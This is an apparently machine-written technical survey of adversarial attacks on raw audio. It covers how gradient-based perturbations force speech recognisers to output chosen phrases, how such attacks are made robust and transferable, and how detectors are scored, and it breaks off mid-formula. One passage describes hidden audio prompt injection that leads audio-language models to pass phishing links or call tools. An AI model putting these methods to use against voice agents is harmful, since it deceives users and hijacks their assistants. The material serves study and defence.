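# Adversarial examples for raw audio: how they are computed, whether they can be detected, and what threat they pose

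## How a speech recogniser reads a waveform, and what an attack changes

An audio adversarial example is a recording altered, usually very slightly, so that a speech recogniser or an audio-language model gives an output that no human listener would expect. The attacker computes a second signal, called the perturbation, and adds it to the recording. A listener hears the original speech, perhaps with a faint hiss, while the software transcribes words that nobody said. The idea came from work on images. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann, 2025) describes the standard example, in which added noise makes a classifier label a photograph of a panda as "gibbon".

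Voice assistants, live captions, meeting transcripts and note-taking tools now rely on speech recognition, so a false transcript can spread widely before anyone checks it against the audio. Researchers still disagree about how serious the danger is, largely because they have tested attacks under very different conditions. The tests differ in whether the audio is supplied as a file or played through a loudspeaker, and in whether the target is a model the researchers hold themselves or a commercial service.

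### From samples to text

A five-second speech clip recorded at 16,000 samples a second is a list of 80,000 numbers. Each sample is a measurement of the microphone signal, stored as a 16-bit whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. The list is called the waveform, and the literature writes it as x. An attacker who tampers with the file can change any of the samples.

One sample carries almost no information about which speech sound it belongs to, but a few hundred consecutive samples do, so most recognisers first cut the waveform into short overlapping pieces called frames. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, uses frames of 25 milliseconds (400 samples) and starts a new one every 10 milliseconds (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). The five-second clip therefore yields about 500 frames. DeepSpeech, an older recogniser that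 became the usual target of early attacks, uses 50 frames a second, which gives 250 for the same clip.

For each frame, the software runs a Fourier transform to find the strength of every frequency in it. It then adds up the power within bands spaced along the mel scale, a scale of pitch modelled on human hearing, and takes logarithms to produce a mel spectrogram. Whisper uses 80 bands, so the clip becomes a grid of roughly 500 by 80, or 40,000 numbers. Many older systems also apply a discrete cosine transform to each frame, which leaves a shorter list called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser from before the neural era, keeps 13 per frame. Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, in *Cocaine Noodles*, point out that this conversion loses information because it treats the sound as constant within a frame and merges neighbouring frequencies. Quite different waveforms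 can therefore produce nearly the same features, and the first attacks on speech recognisers relied on this.

A neural network then turns the features into guesses about text. In DeepSpeech, the network outputs 28 probabilities for every frame: one for each letter, one for the space, and one for a "blank" that stands for no new character. The five-second clip therefore produces 250 rows of 28 probabilities. Speakers hold a sound for longer than one frame, so the same letter tends to be the most probable in several consecutive rows. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain that the decoder merges adjacent repeats into one character, then deletes the blanks. The sequence a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb", with both b's kept because blanks separate them.

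Greedy decoding, the simplest method, takes the most likely character in each frame and then applies this rule. Beam search follows many candidate alignments at once and picks the phrase with the highest combined probability across them. The two methods can transcribe the same clip differently.

Every step before the decoder is differentiable, so anyone with the network's parameters can calculate how a tiny change to sample 41,307 would affect the probability of the letter "q" in frame 129, and can do this for all 80,000 samples in one pass.

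### Three designs in use

DeepSpeech is trained with CTC loss, which scores a phrase over every possible way of aligning it with the frames. Models trained this way predict each frame's character independently of the characters in neighbouring frames. This makes them fast and well suited to live speech, but poor at modelling which words tend to follow which.

Whisper's encoder turns the spectrogram of a 30-second segment into a sequence of internal vectors. Its decoder writes the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the audio and the text so far. The same decoder can also translate speech or identify its language, depending on special tokens at the start of its output. An attacker could therefore try to change the detected language or the task, as well as the transcribed words.

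In an audio-language model, a large language model replaces the decoder. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, sort these models by how they take in sound. Some convert it into discrete tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of sounds, used alongside text tokens. Others project continuous acoustic features into the space where the language model represents words, and a few do both. Discrete tokens make an attack harder to compute, because picking the nearest entry in a vocabulary has no useful derivative. Many of these models can answer questions about a recording as well as transcribe it, and some commercial voice agents built on them can search the web or send email.

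The categories of recogniser design overlap. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a set of models from Meta for more than 1,600 languages, pairs one speech encoder with either a single linear layer trained with CTC or a decoder of the kind found in language models. The encoder learns its own features from the waveform instead of using a spectrogram.

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is an ongoing comparison of speech recognisers. The figures below, from 27 March 2026, compare the main designs. Error rates are averages over several English test sets, and speed is seconds of audio transcribed per second of computing. Models with two decoders are counted twice. The transducer is a fast relative of CTC that has received less attention from attackers.

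| Decoder | Open models | Example | Word error rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 26 | NVIDIA Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 7.40% | 2,730 |
| Transformer (encoder-decoder) | 32 | OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 7.44% | 146 |
| Large language model | 12 | IBM Granite Speech 4.0 1B | 5.52% | 280 |
| Transducer | 8 | NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 6.05% | 3,390 |

Most of the classic attack papers targeted CTC models, and their results still seem relevant because these models remain competitive. CTC models no longer top the accuracy ranking in the table, where the best comes 34th, but they match Whisper's accuracy at almost nineteen times the speed. They can also be the most accurate after fine-tuning. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) reports a median character error rate of 12.0% for CTC models, against 14.8% for encoder-decoder models and 17.8% for those with language-model decoders.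 However, the CTC models in that comparison had also been trained on the most languages before fine-tuning, which may explain their lead.

### What counts as an attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), defines adversarial examples as inputs that stay similar to an original sample but change the model's predictions to ones the attacker chooses. The attacker replaces x with x + δ, where δ is the perturbation, which is also 80,000 numbers long for the five-second clip. There is no agreed standard for how similar the two inputs must be. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) ask that δ be imperceptible "or at least innocuous", which also allows sounds that a listener plainly hears but ignores.

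Suppose the speaker in the clip says "please move the meeting to Monday". An untargeted attack succeeds if the transcript is wrong. A targeted attack succeeds only if the transcript is the sentence the attacker chose, such as "please cancel the meeting". Targeted attacks are much harder, but also much more useful to an attacker. Carlini and Wagner remark that turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" does little for an attacker. Researchers usually measure untargeted attacks by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken. The rate can exceed 100% because a model may add any number of words.

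Attacks on audio-language models often target a behaviour rather than a transcript. Chen and colleagues study an attacker who wants the model to refuse a request, pass on a phishing link or call a tool. The attacker controls the recording but cannot see or control what the user asks about it. One perturbation must therefore work for many unknown questions, which is harder than making a single file produce a chosen transcript.

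The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the goal. White-box attackers know the model's parameters and can compute gradients, the derivatives described above. Black-box attackers can only submit audio and observe the output. NIST also recognises gray-box attackers, who know, for instance, the architecture but not the parameters. It counts adaptive attackers, who know which defences are in place, as white-box.

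*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) notes that companies rarely expose the insides of a production system, so for closed services it is fair to treat white-box results as an upper bound on what attackers can do. The risk is greater when a business builds on an open system, because it has in effect published its recogniser's parameters. Of the 86 systems on the leaderboard of Srivastav and colleagues, 74 are open for anyone to download.

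### How large the perturbation is

Papers report the size of δ in decibels, but they use two different measures. Carlini and Wagner compare peaks:

relative loudness = 20 · log₁₀(largest value in δ ÷ largest value in x)

The figure is negative when the perturbation is quieter than the speech, and it becomes more negative as the perturbation gets quieter. Their first attack averaged −31 dB. Dividing by 20 and raising 10 to that power converts this to a proportion, 10^(−1.55), or about 0.028. If the loudest sample in the five-second clip has the value 20,000, a perturbation at that level changes no sample by more than about 564.

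Makarov and colleagues use the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the two signals as a whole, not just their peaks. It is ten times the logarithm of the ratio of the recording's power to the perturbation's, so here a higher number means a quieter perturbation. *TransferBreaker* (2026), a study of attacks on fine-tuned recognisers, fixes the signal-to-noise ratio at 27 dB, which means the perturbation has about one five-hundredth of the speech's power.

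Converting one measure into the other requires the waveforms, because speech has sharp peaks and many pauses, while a perturbation tends to be steady. Suppose the clip with a peak of 20,000 has a typical (root-mean-square) level of 2,000, and the perturbation with a peak of 564 has a typical level of 282. The relative loudness, which compares the peaks, is −31 dB, but the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the typical levels, is only 17 dB. Dropping the minus sign from a relative loudness of −31 dB therefore doesn't make it comparable with a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 dB from another paper.

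Neither number measures what people hear. At 27 dB, *TransferBreaker* found the speech almost untouched, but a listener might faintly notice the perturbation as a steady hiss between words. A loud sound can also hide a quieter one close to it, so audibility depends on where the energy of δ falls as well as how much there is.

An attack's success also has to be judged together with the size of its perturbation. Makarov and colleagues attacked speech enhancement software, which removes background noise, and tried to make it output a different sentence. They transcribed the output with Whisper and counted word errors against the attacker's sentence. In one series of tests on a model that maps noisy speech directly to clean speech, the average error was 20% with the perturbation at about 13 dB, 45% at 21 dB and 117% at 32 dB. Higher dB values here mean quieter perturbations, and the attack no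 longer worked at 32 dB.

### How to score a detector

A detector is separate software that examines a recording, or the recogniser's response to it, and tries to tell attacked clips from clean ones. Nearly all detectors produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which the detector raises an alarm.

In a test with 1,000 attacked and 1,000 clean clips, a detector might flag 950 of the attacked clips and 20 of the clean ones. Its true-positive rate, the share of attacked clips it flags, would be 95%. Its false-positive rate, the share of clean clips it flags, would be 2%. Its precision, the share of flagged clips that were attacked, would be 950 out of 970, or about 98%.

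Precision depends on how common attacks are, and it is the measure for which laboratory figures are most misleading. If the same detector screens a million clips, of which 100 are attacks, it catches 95 of the attacks but also flags 19,998 benign clips, so fewer than one alarm in 200 is real.

Two further scores don't depend on choosing a threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked clip scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of attacks missed equals the share of clean clips flagged, and lower is better. These scores are useful for ranking detectors, but they are a poor guide to performance at the strict settings a busy service would need. A detector with an area of 0.99 may still miss most attacks when the operator allows only one false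 alarm in 10,000 clips. The most informative figure for a deployed system is the true-positive rate at a stated, very low false-positive rate.

All of these scores also depend on which attacks the test included. A detector that catches 95% of perturbations designed only to fool the recogniser may catch far fewer from an adaptive attacker, who designs them to evade the detector too.

### Work before 2018

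The earliest attacks created new, noise-like sounds instead of modifying recordings. In 2015 Vaidya and colleagues reduced spoken commands to their cepstral coefficients and rebuilt sound from those, producing harsh noises that Google's recogniser could transcribe but people struggled to understand. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, then used full knowledge of CMU Sphinx to synthesise commands. Sphinx recognised a command in 82 of 100 plays from a loudspeaker half a metre away, while only 1 of 377 human transcriptions of such commands captured the meaning. They also built a detector with 99.8% accuracy, though that figure alone doesn't give the false-positive rate. Anyone nearby would still notice the odd sounds in these attacks. Gong and Poellabauer (2018), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, which first appeared in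 2017, instead perturbed the raw waveform of real speech, but they attacked classifiers of gender, emotion and speaker identity rather than transcription. The error of one network that told angry from sad speech rose from 16% to 48%, close to guessing, while ten listeners who heard slightly stronger perturbations still named the emotion correctly every time. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, did attack transcription, with changes so small that listeners could tell the altered clip from the original only 53.73% of the time, where chance is 50%. Their untargeted attacks worked and also transferred to Google Voice, but their targeted attacks only moved the transcript partway towards the chosen phrase, and only when that phrase sounded like the original. Aiming to turn "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" into "a green thank saint frenzier", they got "a green thanked saint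 fredstus savia". When the target sounded very different, the transcript was wrong but not close to the target. They concluded that targeted attacks were much harder on speech than on images, but about six months later Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech output any phrase they chose.

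## Computing a perturbation with the model's gradients

Most white-box work on speech still starts from the attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2018. The attacker must have the recogniser's parameters and be able to supply the altered file directly, with no loudspeaker or microphone in between. With this access, the attacker needs no special knowledge of speech, because finding δ for the five-second clip is a numerical search over 80,000 values.

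### Stating the problem so that gradient descent can solve it

The attacker has a recording x and a target phrase t, and wants the quietest perturbation that makes the recogniser output t:

minimise the relative loudness of δ, subject to C(x + δ) = t

C is the whole recogniser, including the decoder, so C(x + δ) is the transcript of the attacked recording. The condition on this transcript is hard to meet. The samples of x + δ must also fit into 16 bits, which is easy to ensure by clipping any value outside the range.

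Gradient descent improves δ in many small steps, each in the direction that most reduces some quantity. The transcript can't be used to find that direction, because it stays the same over wide ranges of δ and then changes abruptly. If the attacker changes sample 41,307 by one unit, the recogniser will almost certainly still output "please move the meeting to Monday". A search that only checks whether the transcript equals "please cancel the meeting" will therefore fail that check for nearly every δ it tries.

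The usual remedy is to drop the condition and add a penalty for violating it:

minimise (size of δ) + c · ℓ(x + δ, t)

The loss ℓ falls smoothly as the recogniser comes closer to outputting t, and the constant c sets how much loudness the attacker will accept for a given fall in the loss. Carlini and Wagner examined how to choose c in their earlier paper on images, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). If c is zero, the search never leaves the original image. If c is large, the first steps move quickly towards the target regardless of the size of the change, which ends up bigger than necessary. The best value was usually the smallest one that still worked, and they found it by a form of binary search. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, though the changes were then larger.

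Ideally, the loss ℓ would reach zero exactly when the transcript becomes t. Such a loss is simple to define for an image classifier, which outputs one score per class. DeepSpeech outputs 28 probabilities per frame, which a decoder then turns into a phrase, so Carlini and Wagner started with a loss already used to train such networks.

### CTC loss in two frames

Graves et al. (2006), in *Connectionist Temporal Classification*, devised CTC loss for training on recordings whose transcripts carry no timing. As Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, explains, nobody knows in advance which characters of the transcript belong to which part of the audio. The probability of one alignment is the product of its symbols' probabilities, frame by frame. The probability of a phrase is the sum over all alignments that reduce to it under the decoder's rule for repeats and blanks:

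CTC loss(x, t) = −log Σ (probability of each alignment that reduces to t)

For example, a toy recogniser outputs probabilities for three symbols (a, b and blank) in each of two frames. For one recording, it gives (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) in the first frame and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) in the second. The attacker wants the recording to be transcribed as "a" and finds a perturbation that changes the probabilities to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.5).

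| Alignment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| a, a | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |
| a, blank | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| blank, a | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| Total for "a" | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Total for "b", found the same way | 0.52 | 0.25 |

Before the attack, the decoder outputs "b" whether it decodes greedily, picking b and then blank, or chooses the phrase with the highest total probability. The CTC loss for "a" is −ln 0.17, or 1.77. After the attack, both methods output "a", and the loss for "a" falls to −ln 0.46, or 0.78.

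The loss can change even when the transcript doesn't. If the attacker shifts only 0.01 of the first frame's probability from b to a, the transcript remains "b", but the probability of "a" rises from 0.17 to 0.177 and the loss falls from 1.77 to 1.73. Gradient descent can therefore keep reducing the loss in small steps until the transcript becomes "a".

The example also shows a weakness of this loss. A loss of zero guarantees the target phrase, but the attack has already succeeded at 0.78, and the loss would reach zero only if "a" had probability 1. On full sentences, the attack succeeds at a much higher loss, because the probability is spread over a huge number of competing phrases. In one case that Carlini and Wagner plotted, the transcript was correct once the loss fell below 10, where the target phrase has a probability of about 0.00005. Reducing the loss further makes the perturbation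 louder without helping the attacker.

A real clip has too many possible alignments to list. "Please cancel the meeting" has 25 characters, which can be spread over 250 frames in roughly 10⁵⁵ ways. Dynamic programming can still compute the exact sum of the alignments' probabilities. It works through the frames in order and keeps, for each position in the phrase, the total probability of all partial alignments that end there. Allowing a blank before, between and after the characters gives 51 positions, so the whole calculation takes fewer than 13,000 small sums, each of them differentiable.

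### Lowering the limit on loudness

Relative loudness is itself awkward to minimise. It depends only on the largest sample in δ, so its gradient pushes that one sample down and ignores the other 79,999. Then another sample is the largest, and the search oscillates without settling. Carlini and Wagner therefore minimised the sum of squares, which pulls on every sample in proportion to its size, and turned loudness into a fixed limit τ:

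minimise ‖δ‖² + c · CTC loss(x + δ, t), subject to relative loudness of δ ≤ τ

The search starts with a large τ. Each time it finds a perturbation that produces the target phrase, the attacker lowers τ and continues from that perturbation. When the search finds no further solution, the attacker keeps the last perturbation that worked. For the clip with a peak of 20,000, a limit of −20 dB lets each sample change by up to 2,000.

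Each step runs the attacked waveform through the recogniser, computes the loss, and carries the derivatives back through the network and the cepstral transform to the samples. The attack adjusts the whole recording at once, whereas Carlini's earlier work on hidden commands built sounds one frame at a time. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, a version of gradient descent that scales the step for each variable separately. They set the learning rate to 10, which moves a sample by roughly 10 units per step, and allowed up to 5,000 steps.

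They tested the attack on the first 100 test clips of Mozilla's Common Voice, a public collection of recorded sentences, with 10 randomly chosen wrong transcripts as targets for each. Every attempt produced its target to the letter, at an average distortion of −31 dB, which they compare to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. The 95% interval ran from −45 dB, where δ peaks at about 0.6% of the recording's peak, to −15 dB, where it peaks at 18% and a listener would have a fair chance of noticing it. Each extra character in the target raised the distortion by about 0.1 dB.

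One example took about an hour to compute on a single consumer graphics card. Computing ten at once cut this to a few minutes each, so the computation required was no real barrier even in 2018.

### A second stage with a fixed alignment

CTC loss keeps falling as the recogniser becomes more certain of symbols it already gets right. Suppose the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser currently outputs "ABCX". Only the X has to change, but the search also lowers the loss by making the A more certain, which makes the perturbation louder. Carlini and Wagner wanted a loss that ignores a frame once the target symbol has the highest score.

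They took the idea from their work on images. For one frame with scores y and target symbol s, the margin loss is:

ℓ(y, s) = max( (highest score among the other symbols) − (score of s), 0 )

The loss measures how far the target symbol trails the highest-scoring symbol, and it is zero once the target symbol scores highest. Carlini and Wagner print the two terms in reverse order in both the preprint and the published version, though the image paper has them in the right order. Taken literally, the reversed formula would give zero while the attack is failing and a positive loss once it succeeds.

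To use a margin for each frame, the attacker must decide which symbol belongs in which frame. There are too many alignments to try them all, so the attack runs in two stages. The first stage is the CTC attack described above, and the most likely symbol in each frame of the successful example becomes the target for that frame. The second stage starts from the perturbation already found and reduces its size, with the summed margin losses as the penalty. Each frame gets its own constant c because some characters are harder to produce than others, and a single constant large enough for the hardest would make the perturbation louder than necessary for the rest.

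In the two-frame example, the fixed alignment is a, then blank. Before the attack, a trails b by 0.5 in the first frame, and blank already leads in the second, so the total loss is 0.5. After the attack it is exactly zero, where the CTC loss was still 0.78. (Probabilities are used here for simplicity. In practice it's better to compare the network's raw scores, called logits. In the image tests, the margin on logits succeeded every time, while the margin on probabilities succeeded in only 44% to 74% of trials of average difficulty.)

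The second stage lowered the average from −31 to −38 dB, cutting the peak of δ by a little more than half. On images, the choice of loss had made a threefold difference.

The quieter perturbations fool only greedy decoding. Suppose the second stage stops when the probabilities of a, b and blank are (0.42, 0.40, 0.18) in one frame and (0.20, 0.35, 0.45) in the next. The most likely symbols are a and then blank, so the margin loss is zero and a greedy decoder outputs "a". But summing over all alignments gives "a" a probability of 0.31 and "b" 0.38, so beam search outputs "b". In Carlini and Wagner's tests, beam search often produced text closer to the target than to the original, but not identical to the target. For an attacker who doesn't know which decoder a service runs, −31 dB is the more relevant figure.

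They also tried more extreme targets:

| Attack on DeepSpeech | Mean relative loudness | Peak of δ relative to the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Any phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Any phrase, margin loss, greedy decoding only | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Text at 50 characters a second | −18 dB | 13% |
| Speech "heard" in classical music | −20 dB | 10% |
| Silence | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

DeepSpeech can output at most one character per frame, so the theoretical maximum is 50 characters a second. At that rate the five-second clip would carry 250 characters, several times what anyone could say in that time. Only one alignment is possible at this maximum, so the first stage is unnecessary. The five-second music clips, which contained no speech, needed 20,000 steps.

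Silence was by far the easiest target, because the attacker only has to make blank or space the most likely symbol in every frame. Long recordings also seemed easier to attack than short ones, though Carlini and Wagner could not establish this with statistical confidence. They attribute it to the ease of silencing sounds. A long sentence already contains many of the sounds the attacker needs, and the search can silence the others, while in a short recording it has to create the missing sounds.

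### Steps that have no gradient

The derivation so far requires every step before the decoder to be differentiable. Many real systems include a step that isn't, such as compression or a table lookup.

Rounding is the simplest example of a step that blocks the gradient. The search produces fractional sample values, which must be rounded because a file stores whole numbers. A tiny change to a sample usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and no useful gradient passes back through the rounding step. One solution is to round in the forward calculation but compute the gradient as if rounding did nothing. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) calls this the straight-through estimator and credits it to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The estimator is biased. Its gradient has the right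 sign for a single layer of threshold units, but this isn't guaranteed across several layers.

Carlini and Wagner used the estimator to make perturbations that survive MP3 compression. At each step they compressed and decompressed the attacked recording, ran DeepSpeech on the result, and computed the gradient of the CTC loss with respect to the decompressed waveform. They then applied that gradient to δ as if there had been no compression. They concede that single steps are probably wrong, but say the errors average out over many steps.

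*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explains when this should work. If a step returns something close to its input, it behaves much like the identity function, whose derivative is 1. MP3 compression fits this description, since a decompressed file closely follows the original. When a step changes its input more drastically, the attacker can substitute a differentiable function that resembles it, but only in the backward calculation. Using the substitute in both directions made the attack far weaker or made it fail completely. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tried such techniques on nine published defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on blocking or corrupting gradients. The attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly. A step without a usable gradient therefore offers little protection by itself,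 and the same reasoning should apply to a speech service that compresses its input.

The problem is harder for audio-language models that use discrete tokens. An encoder turns each short piece of sound into a vector, and the model finds the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. The entry's number then selects another vector, which represents the token inside the language model. Chen and colleagues point out that the straight-through estimator can't copy the gradient from the token's vector back to the encoder's, because the two have different numbers of dimensions.

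They turned instead to a method from Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, which replaces a hard choice with a weighted mixture. If the encoder's vector lies at distance dₖ from codebook entry k, the entry receives the weight:

wₖ = exp((−dₖ + gₖ)/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp((−dⱼ + gⱼ)/T)

Here gₖ is random noise drawn from the Gumbel distribution, and T is a temperature. Chen and colleagues' printed formula takes the logarithm of the negative distances, which is undefined, but their text treats the distances as logits, as the formula here does. Every weight changes smoothly with the distances, and the distances change smoothly with the waveform, so the weights can be differentiated with respect to the waveform.

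For a codebook of three entries at distances 1, 2 and 4, ignoring the noise, the weights at a temperature of 1 are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. At 0.1 the nearest entry takes nearly all the weight, and at 10 the weights are nearly even, at 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28. According to Jang and colleagues, a low temperature stays close to the real hard choice but makes the gradients erratic, while a high one gives steady gradients but approximates the model less closely. Chen and colleagues set the temperature at 10. They still chose a single token in the forward calculation, so that the model received what it would receive in use, and kept the soft weights for the backward calculation. This let them compute gradients from the language model's answer back to the individual audio samples and attack models of all the designs described earlier, though one with a vocabulary of just 1,000 audio tokens was much more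 resistant than the rest.

### The price of robustness

A perturbation made as quiet as possible only just produces the target phrase, so small changes to the audio can break it. Carlini and Wagner found that random noise too faint to change the transcript of ordinary speech removed the target phrase from their examples. The attack also failed when they played the audio through a loudspeaker.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, had already met the same difficulty with images, which lost their effect when the camera moved or the light changed. Their solution, expectation over transformation, is to optimise for the average result over a whole range of distortions. For a recording that will pick up noise, the problem becomes:

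minimise ‖δ‖² + c · (average over random noise r of CTC loss(x + δ + r, t))

Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the attacker draws fresh noise at every step and uses the gradient for that sample. Over thousands of steps, only changes that help under most kinds of noise accumulate. The same method works for any distortion the attacker can simulate and differentiate. Athalye and colleagues used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs from different angles.

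A perturbation has to be larger to survive distortion, and Athalye and colleagues found that it generally has to grow as the range of distortions widens. On DeepSpeech, making the perturbation survive random noise at −30 dB added about 10 dB to it, and making it survive MP3 compression added about 15 dB. For the clip with a peak of 20,000, this raises the limit on each sample from about 564 to about 1,780 for noise and 3,170 for MP3. The MP3 limit is 16% of the recording's peak, so the perturbation may no longer be nearly inaudible. Anyone claiming that these attacks are both imperceptible and robust needs to measure the loudness of the robust version.

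The random element can also be non-acoustic. Chen and colleagues average over 100 sample instructions, four at a time, to cover the questions a user might ask.

### Later tests on wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper

DeepSpeech was a recurrent network, a design that most newer recognisers don't use. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on seven recognisers of different designs, using 100 clips for each. Three were versions of wav2vec 2.0, which learns general features from unlabelled speech before it is trained to transcribe. All three output the target phrase every time, at signal-to-noise ratios of 32 to 35 dB. So did two Transformers, at 37 and 40 dB. The two older recurrent models were harder to attack, with success rates of 91% at 23 dB and 66% at 14 dB.

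Recurrent networks are not necessarily safer. In the same study, untargeted attacks did more damage to the recurrent models than to the Transformers, a reversal that Olivier and Raj found hard to explain. Carlini and Wagner had also succeeded every time with DeepSpeech, which is recurrent. A gradient attack can fail because the model is robust or because the search gets stuck, and the success rate alone is not enough to tell which. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner suggest testing the attack with no limit on the size of the change. The attack should then succeed on any model, so if it still fails, it needs improving.

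Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, found that the standard attack worked poorly on Whisper. Whisper writes one token at a time, so the loss averages a separate penalty for each token of the target. The first token was especially hard to change, and the attack began to work when they doubled that token's weight in the loss. The target was always "OK Google, browse to evil.com", and an attack counted as a success only if the transcript matched it exactly.

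| Whisper size | English-only: clips fooled | Signal-to-noise ratio | Multilingual: clips fooled | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 16 of 17 | 41.3 dB | 14 of 17 | 36.6 dB |
| Base | 17 of 17 | 38.7 dB | 13 of 17 | 35.1 dB |
| Small | 14 of 17 | 40.0 dB | 9 of 17 | 32.0 dB |
| Medium | 13 of 17 | 40.5 dB | 11 of 17 | 29.5 dB |
| Large | none released | – | 14 of 17 | 26.6 dB |

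Multilingual models needed louder perturbations, and Olivier and Raj think multilingual training may give some protection. The evidence is thin, since each clip changes the success rate by six percentage points. They also write that they counted only successes above 30 dB, but the averages for the two largest multilingual models are below that. Given how much a single change to the loss had helped, these success rates are probably a minimum for what an attacker with the parameters could achieve. Each attempt on the medium model took about 25 minutes on one data-centre graphics card.

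They ran untargeted attacks on 75 clips using projected gradient descent, which raises the loss on the correct transcript step by step and shrinks δ back whenever it exceeds a fixed limit. Whisper Large had a word error rate of 32.6% in white noise as loud as the speech, and 34.1% under a computed perturbation with one ten-thousandth of the speech's power. A Transformer trained on far less data did much worse than the similarly sized Whisper Small in white noise, but about the same under attack. Whisper's enormous training set had made it robust to ordinary noise but, as far as these tests show, gave it no extra protection against untargeted attacks.

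Multilingual Whisper's language detector, which only has to choose one label, is another weak point. Thirty steps at 45 dB usually made the medium model detect the wrong language. Word error rates for Armenian and Lithuanian, which are rare in the training data, then rose above 100%, and the output was mostly a nonsensical mixture of two languages.

*Speech Robust Bench* (2024) found a similar split between the two kinds of robustness in newer models. Whisper and NVIDIA's Canary and Parakeet were the most robust to ordinary noise, but perturbations computed for each recording raised their error rates more than those of wav2vec models, which had performed only moderately well in noise. This ranking is compatible with the perfect score against wav2vec 2.0 above, because the benchmark measured how much an attack raises the error rate, while Olivier and Raj tested whether a long search eventually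 reaches a chosen phrase.

Training on noisy recordings seems to help only a little. *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness* (2024) repeated the targeted attack on models trained with and without added noise. Encoder-decoder models trained from scratch became somewhat harder to attack, but wav2vec and Transformer models improved only slightly. Adding noise when the model is in use had a larger effect in Olivier and Raj's test on the multilingual Whisper Base. It cut the word error rate under a 35 dB untargeted attack from 90.3% to 35.6%, but raised the rate on clean speech from 3.4% to 9.6%, which few services would accept.

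### From one model to another

White-box results matter for closed systems only if a perturbation computed on one model also works on another. With older designs, targeted perturbations almost never did, even between two copies of a model that differed only in their random training seed. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) found an exception. It computed perturbations against wav2vec 2.0 and a related model, HuBERT, at the same time, using 85 clips and a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB. It measured success as the share of target words the model transcribed, which is more lenient than requiring an exact match. Success was 88% and 87% on the two attacked models, and between 50% and 81% on other models pretrained on similar unlabelled speech, whose gradients the attack did not use. It was about 20% on two models pretrained on different data and under 8% on four without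 this kind of pretraining.

To get this result, Olivier and colleagues had to change the procedure. They kept the loudness limit fixed instead of lowering it, and left on dropout, the random disabling of network units that is normally used only in training. Both changes make the search less likely to settle on perturbations that depend on the peculiarities of one model. A company that fine-tunes a public pretrained model and keeps the result private may therefore be more vulnerable than it thinks.

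The most recent work, *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), alters the features that a self-supervised model extracts from speech, then turns them back into sound with a vocoder, a program that synthesises a waveform. It does this because perturbations added directly to the samples often transfer poorly and defences against them are improving. The attack optimised only against Whisper Small. It raised word error rates by 26.6 points more than the best earlier method on recognisers it had no gradients for, and by 36.2 points more on models trained to resist attacks. These results are untargeted, so they show only how far an attacker can disrupt an unknown recogniser.

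## What the length of a waveform does to the search

A five-second clip gives an attacker 80,000 numbers to change. With more numbers, each change can be smaller, because many tiny changes can add up to a large effect on the recogniser. But an attacker without gradients has to search by trial and error, and a longer clip takes more trials to search. The literature calls both effects the "curse of dimensionality". *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) gives it as one reason adversarial examples are so common. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues use it to explain why they are so hard to find in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021).

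### Why small changes add up

The standard argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their simplest model multiplies each sample by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. A perturbation changes that score by w·δ. If no sample may change by more than ε, the attacker does best to add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract it wherever the weight is negative:

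largest change in score = ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

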